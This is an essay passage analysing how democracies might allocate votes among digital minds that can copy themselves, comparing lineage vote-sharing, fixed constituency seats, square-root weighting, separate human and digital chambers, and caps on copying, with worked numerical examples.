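A lineage could use its vote in at least three ways. The state could divide it equally, so that each of the 100 Adas casts a hundredth of a vote. The Adas could vote among themselves and cast the lineage's whole vote for the winning side. Or a trustee could cast it for them, using her own judgement about what is best for the lineage. She might be the original Ada, a member the others elect, or an outsider.

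The choice makes no difference as long as the Adas agree and any trustee respects their view. Now suppose 45 of the 100 Adas come to oppose the proposal.

| How the lineage uses its vote | All 100 in favour | 55 in favour, 45 against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 40 to 60 | 39.55 to 60.45 |
| Block vote | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Trustee | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 or 39 to 61, as she decides |

Equal division is the only method that guarantees the dissenters any effect on the count, but it can compromise secrecy. If Ada's is the only lineage with more than one member, anyone can work out from a published total of 39.55 that 45 Adas voted against the proposal. Officials could avoid this by publishing only which side won.

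With one divided lineage among 99 ordinary voters, the three methods never differ by more than one vote. They can differ much more if most voters belong to lineages. Suppose each of the original hundred voters has become a lineage of 100. Under block voting, a proposal passes if 51 lineages support it, and each lineage needs only 51 members in favour, so the proposal can pass with the support of 2,601 of the 10,000 members. Under equal division, the same proposal would fail by 26.01 votes to 73.99.

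A trustee is most useful when members cannot easily vote for themselves, for instance because each runs for only a few minutes or thinks a thousand times more slowly than a human. But a trustee is a poor substitute for voting when members can vote. Opponents of votes for women argued that husbands and fathers already represented women. If the original Ada were trustee for life, her copies would be in much the same position as women without the vote, and even 99 dissenters could not stop her from voting for the proposal. An elected trustee is safer, because a majority of the Adas could replace her.

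Under equal division, a neighbour's vote has 100 times the weight of an Ada's, the same ratio as in a lottery that draws lineages first. Under a trusteeship, an ordinary Ada has no vote, so the ratio is infinite unless we count her say in choosing the trustee.

Block voting can give members more influence than the ratio suggests. If each Ada were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, any one of them would have about an 8% chance of deciding the lineage's vote, and so about 8% of a neighbour's influence instead of 1%. But copies who mostly agree rarely come close to a tie, and even at 55 to 45 no single Ada can change the result.

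### Copying within a lineage

Even when a lineage's total is fixed, a member can copy herself to win a vote within the lineage, as Ada did to win one in her country. Suppose the Adas vote as a block and are split 55 to 45 in favor of a proposal. One of the dissenters makes 11 copies of herself, giving her side 56 of the 111 members. The lineage changes sides, and the proposal fails by 39 to 61.

The reader's version of the rule prevents this, because each maker divides only her own share. The dissenter and her 11 copies would have a hundredth of the lineage's vote between them, and the internal result would stay at 55 to 45. But this version also makes voting power more unequal. Each of the twelve would have a 1,200th of a vote, compared with a neighbour's full vote.

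The timing of copying can then matter too. If Ada makes ten copies one after another and gives each copy half of her remaining vote, the first copy gets half a vote and Ada ends up with 1/1,024 of a vote. If she makes all ten at once and they share equally with her, each of the eleven has 1/11 of a vote. A law would have to specify the division or require the maker to settle it beforehand.

The rules would also have to cover what happens to a share when its holder dies. If the share lapses, an Ada who outlives her 99 copies has a hundredth of a vote for the rest of her life. If it passes to the survivors, the 55 supporters would gain influence by deleting the 45 dissenters. Passing shares to survivors seems fairer, but only if the state investigates deaths within a lineage as seriously as other deaths.

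### Copies that have lived apart

Taken literally, the rule never lets a copy leave her lineage. A copy of Ada who moved abroad thirty years ago, changed her profession and raised a family would still have a hundredth of a vote. A registry could enforce this with only the date of copying and her maker's name, but she could reasonably ask why a decision Ada made thirty years ago still determines her vote.

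The state could let a copy found her own lineage after enough time or enough change. In an example from Schwitzgebel, two duplicates separate for twenty years but keep nearly identical personalities and live nearly identical lives, perhaps in parallel virtual realities. Each would get a whole vote under a test of time but not under a test of change. He suggests that living independently might matter in itself, since someone who loves one of the two loves that one in particular.

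Time is also easier to record than difference. To measure difference, the registry would have to examine both minds' memories, habits and relationships, which would be severely intrusive. Measuring difference would also encourage copies to exaggerate how much they had changed. If officials treated political disagreement as evidence of change, a copy could gain a full vote by pretending to oppose her maker until the registry released her.

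*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* predicts that "same person" will become a matter of degree among minds that can copy themselves. A copy's vote could likewise grow from a hundredth towards one as she became a separate person. But a lineage of 100 would regain its advantage early. Once each of the 99 copies had slightly more than a fifth of a vote, the lineage would have more than 21 votes, including Ada's own, and her proposal would pass if they all still agreed.

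### Copies made without consent

If a thief made several copies of Ada, the rule, read literally, would divide her vote between her and the copies, and she would lose most of it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, so the rule could take voting power from someone who was already the victim of serious crimes.

It would also give the thief a way to win elections. Suppose 11 of the 60 opponents are digital minds, and the thief steals them, makes 99 copies of each and edits the copies to favour the proposal. Each victim keeps a hundredth of a vote, and the edited copies get the rest. The proposal then passes by 50.89 to 49.11, although no lineage has more than one vote. The rule still lets people take over another lineage's share, even though it stops Ada from enlarging her own.

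A better rule would divide the thief's vote among the copies and leave the victim's whole. If the thief was one of the 40 supporters, he and the copies would share one vote, and the proposal would fail by 40 to 60. This rule doesn't work if the thief is a foreigner or a company, with no vote to divide. The state would then have to either leave the copies without votes, although they had done nothing wrong, or create new votes for them, which would reward a company for stealing and copying sincere supporters of its cause.

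To apply either version, a registry would need to know who authorised each copy and who ran it. An authorisation signed before the copy started running would be better evidence than one signed afterwards, when the new copies might be under the thief's control. Officials would also have to check whether anyone was pressured to sign, because an employer could collect thousands of valid signatures by making copying a condition of keeping a job.

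### Merged and blended minds

*How robots and monsters might break* (2015) describes a being that divides into a million individuals, claims a vote for each, and may later merge back into one. If every individual had one vote, election officials would have to accept all million votes or justify refusing most of them. Under the lineage rule, each of the million would have a millionth of a vote, and the merged being would have one vote again, so it would gain nothing by dividing before an election.

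Mergers between lineages are harder to handle. If Ada and her neighbour Ben merge completely, the new mind must get two votes to keep the total fixed. A rich mind could then buy votes by paying other people to merge with it. If Ada paid 11 opponents to merge with her, and the merged mind kept her opinion of the river, the proposal would pass by 51 to 49. If a merged mind had only one vote, she would need to absorb 21 opponents to win by 40 to 39. This rule makes buying the result more expensive, but it also takes a vote from people who merge for nonpolitical reasons.

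The registry would need to record which minds took part in a merger and what share of the votes each brought. It would also need a rule for dividing the votes if the merged mind later split. Partial mergers would be harder to record. If Ada absorbed Ben's memories of one summer, the state would have to decide whether any of his vote transferred to her.

Building a new mind from parts of several others resembles having a child more than copying oneself. Schwitzgebel imagines two AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, who blend their initial parameters, add some random variation and raise the resulting infant together. If the child shares her parents' votes, each of the three has two thirds of a vote. If they have a second child, each of the four has half a vote. A human couple's children would each get a whole vote at 18, so this rule would treat the AI family worse because of how its children came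 into existence.

If the child instead founds a new lineage, Ada can mix 99% of herself with 1% of a friend and claim that the result is a child. There is no obvious line between a child and a copy. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from raising an infant, through choosing a toddler or adolescent from a library of earlier models and varying it, to duplicating one's current self.

The state might count a mind as new only if no existing lineage supplied more than half of it. The registry would then need to know every source and how much each contributed. But these percentages are a poor guide to how the child will vote, because a small edit can reverse someone's view of the river while a large one may leave it unchanged. Ada could also blend herself equally with an ally who cared just as much about clean water. Their children would probably support the proposal and would count as new people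 under any reasonable test of descent. Only a limit on how fast or how cheaply people could make such children would stop them from using the children to win votes.

### Models that descend from nobody

Current AI systems don't descend from a person whose vote they could share, and it is unclear how many of them there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or 18. The same name may refer to a base model, to a version with further training, or to a single conversation. Counting machines doesn't help, because one conversation can move between many chips and, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, the same hardware may run several models.

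Schwitzgebel (2024) asks in *AI and Democracy* whether the number of times a program is running should affect its votes. Under the lineage rule, that number has no effect if each model counts as one lineage, so a company gains no votes by running more instances. The state still has to decide whether the model gets a vote at all. Dearnaley and Herd's system would give it none. That is a serious exclusion if the model has moral status, because there is no original whose vote could represent it.

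Giving each model one vote also makes it politically important what counts as a model. A company could produce 21 slightly different versions of a model that supported the river proposal, and the proposal would pass by 61 to 60. The registry could treat all versions trained from the same base model as one lineage. It would then need records of which model each version started from, who trained it and with what. Those records would not settle every case, since a company can train a new model from scratch on an old one's answers. The new model might then share most of the old one's opinions without inheriting any of its parameters.

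A model that held a million conversations at once would probably need a trustee to cast its vote, since dividing one vote among the conversations would be pointless. Its developer would know it best but would be a bad choice, because a company that controlled the vote of every model it made would have a reason to make more models.

Arbel and colleagues propose grouping AIs by their goals so that the law can hold the right ones responsible. In their example of twins called Anna and Betty, punishing Anna will not deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, the law must treat them as one, because one will happily take the blame for the other. Arbel and colleagues would put AIs in charge of human-owned "algorithmic corporations". These companies would control the money and computing power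 that the AIs need to pursue their goals, so the AIs would have a reason to share control only with others with the same goals.

This may be a good way to decide who pays for damage, but a poor way to allocate votes. Someone who wanted 21 votes could found 21 companies. Grouping by goals would also merge two unrelated AIs because they agreed, even if each had reached its opinion independently. Shared goals matter for liability because they determine whom a punishment deters. To allocate votes, the state needs to know whether somebody manufactured the agreement, which depends on the AIs' history.

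### Disguised copies

Ada could try to gain votes by changing each of her copies slightly and registering it as an unrelated newcomer. Under the rule, an altered copy is still a copy and shares Ada's vote. Enforcing this requires evidence of each newcomer's origin, because a registry that checked only for similarity would be as easy to evade as Gitcoin's grouping of donors by the projects they supported.

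The registry doesn't have to be perfect to protect the river vote. If 20 disguised copies escape detection, the vote is tied at 60 each, and if 21 escape, the proposal passes. Officials therefore have to catch at least 79 of 99 disguised copies, or about 80%. But if Ada makes 1,000, they have to catch 980. In general, if a fraction *e* of disguised copies escape detection, she needs to make about

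*21 / e*

copies to win. If 1% escape, that comes to 2,100. At 1,000 dollars a copy, her expected cost is 2.1 million dollars instead of the 21,000 she would need under a head count. At ten dollars a copy, it is 21,000. The rule is fully copy-resistant only if nobody can falsify their descent. With an imperfect registry, its protection again depends on the price of a copy.

A reliable registry would have to include minds running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor such computers anyway, mainly to protect digital minds from imprisonment and abuse. They suggest giving a digital inspector full access to the machine. It would report any crime and then discard its other memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. The same inspector could look for unregistered copies. This would be less intrusive than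 a human search, though people would have to trust that the inspector running on their machine matched the public code.

The state must also decide how to treat a mind whose origin is undocumented. If it presumes that the mind is a newcomer, Ada has a reason to destroy her records. If it presumes that the mind is somebody's copy, a digital refugee whose home country never kept records may have no vote of her own, and the state could not make her share one either, because nobody would know whose copy she was.

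### Losing a vote through someone else's act

The main objection to the lineage rule is that a person can lose nearly all her political weight because of what somebody else did. A hundred Adas may pay a hundred people's taxes and obey the same laws as everyone else, but they share one vote between them. The 99 copies could not have prevented this, because they did not exist when Ada decided to copy herself.

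Defenders can reply that each copy remembers making it, knowing that everyone who woke up afterwards would have a hundredth of a vote.

But democracies don't usually let citizens give up their votes by contract. Ada could not legally sign over 99% of her vote to 99 strangers. Sharing it with copies is easier to defend because they start with her convictions, but this defense weakens as they diverge. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs. An AI's maker may have engineered its consent, or an unusually compliant mind may copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want such workers. This warning would apply to a million copies who all remember agreeing to a tiny vote.

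A second reply is that giving each copy a whole vote would create an incentive to copy. Ada could still buy elections by making copies, and her neighbours would lose political weight as a result. If she made 99 copies, each neighbour's share of the vote would fall from 1/100 to 1/199. Somebody has to bear the effects of her decision, and it seems fairer for this to fall on those who remember making it than on their neighbours. This argument gives no reason to reduce the vote of a theft victim, or of a child whom two parents built from parts of themselves.

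Some defenders may add that a copy with a hundredth of a vote is no worse off, because the state would have forbidden Ada to make her if it had to give her a whole vote. This argument would justify too much, since an employer could also use it to defend paying a copy nothing, as long as her life was worth living and he would not otherwise have had her made.

The objection becomes more serious as lineages grow. Suppose a country has 10 million humans and a thousand of the clans that Hanson forecasts, with a million members each. The clans would make up 99% of the population but have about 0.01% of the votes. Clans should not gain votes by growing, because that would reward copying, but this doesn't show that one vote is right for a million people who have lived apart for decades. If each clan's weight were the square root of its membership, the clans would together have about 9% of the votes,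 but each clan could again gain influence by making more copies.

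## Fixed seats for constituencies and separate chambers

Voters can also be grouped by region rather than by descent. A country could give each region a fixed number of seats, so that a region gains none when the number of copies in it grows. Officials would not have to trace who copied whom, but they would have to know which region each voter belongs to, which is harder to determine for software than for a person with a home.

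### Two legislatures that favour small states

The United States Senate gives every state two seats. At the 2020 census California had 39.5 million people and Wyoming 577,000, so Wyoming had about 69 times as many senators per resident. The 26 smallest states, which together elect a majority of the Senate, had less than 18% of the fifty states' population.

The small states made equal seats in the Senate a condition of forming the union. James Madison defended the arrangement in *The Federalist* mainly as a necessary compromise. He added that it recognised the states' remaining sovereignty, and that no law could pass without a majority of the people, through the House of Representatives, and a majority of the states, through the Senate. The Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so the inequality between voters in large and small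 states is almost impossible to remove.

The European Parliament uses a milder rule called *degressive proportionality*. *Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament* (2011) quotes the definition from a 2007 report by Alain Lamassoure and Adrian Severin, under which each member from a more populous state must represent more citizens than each member from a less populous one, but no state may have more seats than a more populous one. European law also limits each state to between 6 and 96 seats. In the Parliament of 720 members that took office in 2024, Germany has 96 seats for about 83 million people and Malta has 6 for fewer than 600,000. Each German member represents about 870,000 people, roughly nine times as many as each Maltese member, who represents about 95,000.

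*European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011) quotes two principles that the European Parliament uses to justify giving small states more seats per head: plurality between political parties and solidarity among states. If Malta had only one member, only its largest party would be represented. In return for more seats per head, small states accept that large states will still have more seats in total.

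A group of mathematicians led by Geoffrey Grimmett proposed the Cambridge Compromise, a formula for such allocations. It gives every state the same base number of seats and distributes the rest in proportion to population, rounding fractions up and capping each state at 96 seats. The proportional part would reward copying. Suppose Ada's country has ten constituencies of ten people each and a parliament of 100 seats, half of them shared equally and half by population. If Ada's 99 copies all live in her constituency, its allocation rises from 10 seats to about 32, ignoring rounding. A ceiling would stop this growth only once the constituency reached it.

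Politicians have so far preferred bargaining to formulas. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) reports that the Parliament's constitutional committee accepted none of the four methods it heard about at a 2017 workshop. The Cambridge Compromise would have taken seats from middle-sized states. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) tried to avoid such losses by guaranteeing each state its existing seats. This guarantee fixed 678 of the 700 seats and the degressivity rule fixed another 16, so the formula had only six left to distribute. A country that expected mass copying would need to agree on each region's share of seats beforehand, because a region that already had many copies would bargain for more.

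### Copies that stay and copies that move

Now suppose each of the ten constituencies has one seat and splits 4 to 6 against the river proposal. Representatives support the proposal only if most of their constituents do, so none of them support it at the start.

If all 99 copies stay in Ada's constituency, they carry it by 103 votes to 6, but the proposal still loses by one seat to nine. Even a million copies there would not win a second seat. However, the weight ratio is now 10.9, because 109 people share Ada's seat while ten share each of the others. Ada's nine original neighbours made no copies, but each of their votes has less than a tenth of its former weight, and the Adas always choose their representative. A lineage rule would reduce the voting weight of only the maker and her copies, whereas fixed seats reduce it for everyone in the constituency.

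If copies may move, fixed seats make Ada's task easier. Three copies turn a 4–6 loss in a constituency into a 7–6 win, so she can win six of the ten seats with 18 copies, three in each of six constituencies. Under a head count she would need 21. Her side wins the parliament with 58 supporters out of 118, and the weight ratio is only 1.3, much closer to equal than in the case where the rule stopped her.

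The saving is larger in a large country. If *C* constituencies each have a margin of *d* votes against her, she needs

*(d + 1) × (the smallest whole number above C/2)*

copies, because votes beyond a bare majority, or in the constituencies she gives up, would be wasted. In a country of 100 million that divides 60 to 40 in each of ten equal constituencies, that comes to 12,000,006, against 20,000,001 for a head count. With a thousand constituencies it is close to half the head-count figure.

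Where her allies live also matters. Suppose the same 40 supporters were spread so that five constituencies favoured the proposal by 6 to 4 and a sixth, Ada's own, opposed it by 6 to 4. Three copies would then be enough to win the sixth seat and a majority in parliament, without any of them having to move.

When constituencies of unequal size have the same number of seats, winning a seat can take far fewer copies in a small constituency than in a large one. Donald Trump won Wyoming by about 123,000 votes in the 2024 presidential election, and Kamala Harris won California by about 3.2 million. If Senate races had the same margins and copies could vote, overturning the result in Wyoming would take about a twenty-sixth as many copies as in California.

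Fixed seats therefore need rules about registration. A digital mind may run in one city, work in another and transfer to a third within seconds, so the location of her computer is a poor guide to where she lives. The state could instead register each copy in the constituency where her maker was registered when the copy started running. That would hold Ada's lineage to one seat, but it would not stop a coalition. One supporter in each of six constituencies could make three copies, perhaps with a company paying for all 18, and the proposal would win six seats without anyone moving.

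Tying votes to a place also creates problems. A copy who takes a job in another region would still vote in the town she left and have no say where she lives. The state could let her transfer her vote after several years' residence, but a maker whose copies support themselves could wait out that period and then shift their votes to another constituency. The state could also limit how many members of one lineage may join a constituency's roll each year, but that would require a register of lineages, which fixed seats seemed to make unnecessary.

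The boundaries and each constituency's number of seats have to stay fixed too. If the country redistributed seats by population after every census, as the United States does for its House of Representatives, Ada's constituency would get more than half the seats because it would contain 109 of the 199 people.

If a proposal needs a majority of both constituencies and people, moving copies no longer reduces the number Ada needs. Her 18 copies win six seats but lose the popular vote by 58 to 60, so she again needs 21. If her copies cannot move, no number is enough. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, has a similar rule. Most of its decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so one country could not block a law alone even if copying gave it more than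 35% of the population.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed weighting each group by the square root of its membership. This rule falls between equal seats, which don't depend on a group's size, and proportional seats, which reward a group for every extra member. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), the founders of the United Nations were still working out its institutions at the time, and Penrose thought that weights proportional to population failed to account for the elementary statistics of majority voting.

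Suppose that a group has *N* members, that *N* is odd, and that each member decides how to vote by tossing a fair coin. One member's vote settles the group's choice only if the others split evenly. For large *N* the probability of that is about

*√(2 / (πN))*.

In a group of 101 it is 8%, and in a group of 401 it is 4%, so quadrupling the group halves each member's chance. The group's representative then casts *w* votes in a council. If the chance that those votes decide the council's choice is proportional to *w*, a member's influence on the final result is proportional to

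*w / √N*.

Everybody has the same voting power if a group's number of votes, *w*, is proportional to √*N*, where *N* is its number of members. A group with four times as many members as another should therefore have twice as many votes.

Penrose also reasoned from the size of majorities. If *N* people vote by coin toss, the average gap between the two sides is about √(2*N*/π). In a group of 101 that is about eight votes, so a representative who votes with the majority represents, on average, a net total of only eight people.

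The derivation assumes that a representative's power is proportional to her votes. This may not be true in a small council, as when three blocs with 49, 49 and 2 votes had equal power. The assumption is safer with more members. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, calculated each country's influence in a council of 27 European countries with square-root weights. Under simple majority, each country's share of the influence was within 5% of its share of the votes.

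Treating votes as coin tosses is a much stronger assumption, since it requires members to vote independently and to be equally likely to vote either way. Grimmett compares this with models in which something pushes the whole group in one direction. His formulas give the following results for a group of 101, with a line added for copies who always agree.

| How the 101 members vote | Chance that one vote decides the group's choice | Average margin |
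|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 8% | 8 |
| All have the same chance of voting yes, which may be anything from 0 to 100% | 1% | 51 |
| All have the same chance of voting yes, either one third or two thirds | 0.02% | 34 |
| All are copies who always agree | 0% | 101 |

The two square-root laws diverge when members influence one another. An individual's chance of deciding the group's choice falls sharply, while the average margin grows to a large part of the membership. Grimmett argues that the margin is then the better basis for Penrose's weights, and *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* likewise sets each representative's weight by the net number of voters the representative speaks for. This weight should grow with the square root of the population if members vote independently, and in proportion to the population if a common cause moves them all.

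Copies are the extreme case of a common cause. A representative of 100 Adas who always agree speaks for all 100, so Penrose's argument implies that the representative should have 100 votes. Grimmett describes a version of the argument by Werner Kirsch that chooses weights to bring the council's margin as close as possible, on average, to the margin in a direct vote of the whole population. Ada can win the direct vote by copying herself, so a council that closely matches that vote will let her win too. Penrose wanted a fair way to pass a head count through representatives, so his rule gives no reason to depart from the head count itself.

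### The evidence against the square root

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the square-root rule on real elections. If everyone voted by coin toss, typical percentage margins would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so a state with four times as many voters as another would have half its typical margin. For the margins in every American state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16, which means that a state with four times the voters typically had a margin only about a fifth smaller. American legislative elections and European national elections also gave figures closer to 0 than to −0.5.

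Gelman and colleagues attributed this to swings in opinion that move a whole region or country at once, and tested the explanation with a simulation. They removed the national swing from each year's results, shuffled the congressional districts at random and assembled imaginary states from them. In those states the best-fitting exponent was −0.494, almost exactly Penrose's −0.5. The mathematics was sound, but voters in real states are not independent. They conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights are unfair to people in large states.

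Some defenders of the rule answer that a constitution should not depend on how people currently vote, and that someone who knows nothing about future disputes would naturally treat votes as independent coin tosses. Gelman and colleagues reply that other general models are possible starting points, including some in which margins do not shrink with size. Grimmett calls the assumptions behind the square root fragile but offers no better weights, because he thinks the choice needs political judgement as well as mathematics.

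*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) finds that if voters in different countries influence one another, almost any set of voting weights for their representatives is close to the best available once populations are large. Copies of one mind who have settled in every constituency would have much the same effect as this cross-border influence, because they would push all the representatives the same way.

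### How square-root weights reward copying and division

As a compromise between equal and proportional weights, square-root weighting slows Ada down but does not stop her. With 99 copies, her constituency has a weight of √109, or 10.4, against 28.5 for the other nine together, so the proposal fails. With 801 copies, which cost 8,010 dollars at ten dollars each, her constituency outweighs the other nine combined.

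If her copies may settle anywhere, she needs only 15. Putting three in each of five constituencies wins those five and raises their weight to √13 each, or 18.0 in total, while the five that still oppose her have 15.8.

| Rule | All copies stay in Ada's constituency | Copies settle where they like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote of everyone | 21 | 21 |
| One vote per constituency | no number is enough | 18 |
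| Constituencies weighted by population | 81 | 15 |
| Constituencies weighted by the square root of population | 801 | 15 |
| Majority of constituencies and of people | no number is enough | 21 |

Under square-root weights, a group also gains weight by splitting up. A group of 100 has a weight of 10, but four groups of 25 have a weight of 5 each, or 20 altogether. In general, dividing a group into *g* equal parts multiplies its weight by √*g*, the same gain a voter gets under quadratic voting by dividing her credits among several identities. With 99 copies, Ada's constituency would outweigh the rest of the country if it could divide into eight.

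Giving every constituency the same number of seats creates an even stronger reason to split, because each new constituency gets a full allocation. In 1889 Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states instead of one, so the Dakotas have four senators instead of two. The American constitution does not let a state divide without the consent of Congress. A country with a lineage rule faces the same temptation when it decides whether two branches of a lineage have become separate.

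### One chamber for humans and one for digital minds

The groups could also be humans and digital minds. Suppose that 80 of the original hundred are humans and 20 are digital minds, that each kind has its own chamber, and that a law needs a majority in both. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone votes in person. The humans oppose the river proposal by 56 to 24, and the digital minds support it by 16 to 4. Ada's 99 copies raise the vote in the digital chamber to 115 to 4, but the proposal still fails because the human chamber opposes it.

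Such a veto would protect the humans if digital minds came to outnumber them. It would also protect digital minds while there are only 20 of them. They would lose any general vote that divided the two kinds, but with their own chamber they could block a law that made it easier to delete them. At that stage, each digital mind has four times the weight of a human. If there were later ten million humans and a billion digital minds, each human would have a hundred times the weight of a digital mind.

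But two chambers make it easier for Ada to block laws. Suppose the humans favour a law by 50 to 30 and the digital minds favour it by 12 to 8, with Ada among the eight opponents. If she makes four copies of herself, the digital chamber ties and the law fails, although 62 of the 104 people support it. In a single combined vote, she would have needed 24 copies to force a tie. Whichever digital mind copied herself most would then control the chamber meant to represent all of them, so that chamber would need its own copy-resistant rule, such as one vote for each lineage.

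Giving each chamber a veto also favours existing law, much as virtual votes for the status quo do. If each chamber independently approves 60% of proposals, only 36% pass both. Which side this disadvantages depends on the existing law. If digital minds begin without the right to own property, their veto can't help them obtain it, while the humans can keep the law as it is by doing nothing.

Some decisions cannot wait for the chambers to agree, but each way of ending a deadlock gives one side a reason to cause it. A country needs a budget every year, and a chamber that doesn't mind a shutdown can use the deadline to extract concessions. The constitution could keep last year's budget in force, but that again favours the status quo. A joint session of everyone would bring back the head count, and with it Ada's majority. A joint session of ten delegates from each chamber, split in the same proportions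 as their chambers, would pass the river proposal by 11 to 9 even before anyone made a copy, although 60 of the 100 people oppose it.

A veto also has to hold when the larger side wants to ignore it. Shulman and Bostrom ask how a policy that protects humans could last once digital minds outnumber and outpace them, and suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Bostrom and Shulman add that a state could copy minds that are committed to enforcing a constitution, including its protections for minorities. They note that a tyranny could use the same technique equally well. The technique also relies on mass-producing minds with chosen political loyalties, which the two chambers were supposed to guard against.

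### Who sits in which chamber

The simplest test for assigning minds to chambers is what they run on, but it gives odd results when that changes. A woman who has her brain emulated as her body fails would be moved to the other chamber with the same memories and opinions. If the state let her stay in the human chamber because she began life as a human, her copies would have as good a claim to stay, and 33 copies of an emulated human would pass the river proposal there by 57 to 56. Letting people choose their chamber would fail in the same way, since Ada could send her copies wherever they were most useful.

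Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. An emulated human might have more in common with her human relatives than with a trading program, yet if constituencies were divided by substrate, such programs would help choose her representatives.

Assigning voters to chambers by substrate does not strictly violate Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination, because they allow beings of equal status to be treated differently for practical reasons. The practical reason here is that digital minds can copy themselves easily, but substrate is only a rough guide to that ability. A digital mind that cannot be duplicated or leave its machine is no more able to distort the vote count than a human is. Putting it in the digital chamber would give it a different vote only because of what it is made of, which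 is discriminatory in the ordinary sense.

It would be fairer to divide the chambers by whether people can duplicate themselves quickly, regardless of what they run on. We would accept this rule for humans, because a human who could make adult duplicates in an afternoon would join the chamber for fast copiers too. However, officials would have to verify that minds in the other chamber really could not be copied, and a theft or a new invention could change that overnight.

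Supporters of a chamber for humans might appeal instead to the special ties within a community. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this argument would also apply to digital minds who had become part of the community, for example as advisers or colleagues. We may be closer to some of them than to humans on the other side of the world.

### Power-sharing in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia and Herzegovina has had fixed shares for groups since the Dayton agreement ended its war in 1995. The constitution in that agreement gives the upper chamber five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb members, and every law needs that chamber's approval. If most of one group's members declare that a proposal would harm their people's vital interests, it needs a majority in each of the three groups to pass. The chamber also can't do business unless at least three members of each group attend, so any three members of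 one group can halt it by staying away.

The peace has held, and the groups might not have signed without these guarantees. But the parties have been slow to agree. After the election of October 2010, they took more than a year to settle on a national government. The vetoes were one cause, because parties that can block each other have less reason to hurry, but rival parties also quarrelled over posts.

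Bosnia and Herzegovina's ethnic categories have proved hard to change. In the 2013 census, Bosniaks made up about 50% of the population and Croats 15%, but both groups have the same number of seats in the upper chamber, so a Croat has more than three times a Bosniak's weight there. Citizens who are not Bosniak, Croat or Serb cannot sit in that chamber or stand for the three-member presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2009 that it was discriminatory. In 2014 the court also ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who wanted to stand simply as a citizen of the country. By 2024 parliament still had not amended the constitution, because the reform needed the consent of parties that owed their position to the existing categories.

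In a country with separate chambers for humans and digital minds, a blended mind, or a human with most of her memory on a chip, could find herself in Zornić's position. Politicians in each chamber would also have a reason to remind voters of the differences between the two groups, even after most people had stopped caring about them. An expiry date would help. For instance, the chambers could merge after 30 years unless both voted to stay separate. But if digital minds had multiplied in the meantime, humans would lose their veto just when they were most outnumbered.

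Plurality similarly objects that power-sharing in general follows historical lines of oppression that may no longer matter, and can harden existing divisions. It suggests letting the groups change with the data. A statistical analysis would find the factors that make people vote together and treat those factors as the real voters. A hundred Adas would then count as roughly one factor, and nobody would have to declare what kind of mind she was. But the groups would no longer be fixed, and a maker could get round the analysis as attackers got round Gitcoin's groups, by varying how her copies voted.

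## Keeping one vote per person and limiting copying instead

A country could keep one vote per person by limiting how many copies each person may make. If the state enforces the limit, people can't get around it by varying how their copies vote. The country could also keep one vote per person by accepting whatever majority the copies form, or keep equal votes among humans alone by leaving digital minds off the electoral roll and protecting them in other ways.

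The best argument for limiting copies instead of diluting votes is that a copy that never exists can't be wronged. A copy with a hundredth of a vote has a complaint at every election, whereas if the state refuses Ada a permit to make a copy, only Ada can complain. Limits can also keep a basic income affordable, and Bostrom and Shulman also want them to stop firms from creating minds whose lives would go badly. If a country needs a licensing office for those reasons, the office could protect its elections too.

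### Permits, quotas and bonds

Suppose each mind may make one copy a year. Copies are minds too, so Ada's lineage can double every year. After five years, its 32 members and her 39 allies outvote the 60 opponents. A limit of one copy per lineage would prevent that, but 21 of the 40 supporters could still make one copy each and win by 61 to 60. If all hundred people used their allowance, the proposal would fail by 80 to 120, the same proportion as before. An equal quota therefore favours whichever side is keener to copy.

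A national cap is stricter. If new minds may add at most 1% a year to an electorate of 100 million, they can add at most about 4.06 million voters over a four-year term. Even if one side's supporters got every permit, they could not reverse a result wider than about 52 to 48 by the next election by copying alone. Reversing a 60 to 40 result would take 19 years, roughly as long as raising a child to voting age.

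The state still has to decide who gets the permits. An auction would sell many of them to whoever had the most to gain from extra votes. A lottery with one entry per person and no resale would be harder to influence with money, though a company could still pay winners who support it to copy themselves and pay other winners not to.

A bond limits copying by making it more expensive. *Digital People FAQ*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical law under which nobody may start a digital person without a prepaid server contract that lasts until, say, 100 years after the birth of the human original. The same requirement applies to digital people who copy themselves. The rule is meant to protect the copies, but it would also make extra votes expensive. If running a mind costs a dollar a day, 21 copies cost 630 dollars for a 30-day campaign. With 70 years of upkeep paid in advance,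 they cost about 537,000 dollars, ignoring interest.

Copies in the same scenario owe their creators nothing, and this rule matters as much as the bond. A creator who has to pay for 70 years' upkeep can't recover the expense by claiming a copy's wages, though Ada's copies might still repay her out of loyalty. A bond based on upkeep won't stop a company that expects to make 10 million dollars from a clean river. It will mostly stop people without savings from copying themselves, so the minds who do multiply will be those with rich backers.

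Making new copies wait before they can vote adds little to this, though it gives a legislature time to notice a growing bloc and lower the cap before any of the copies vote.

### What it takes to enforce a limit

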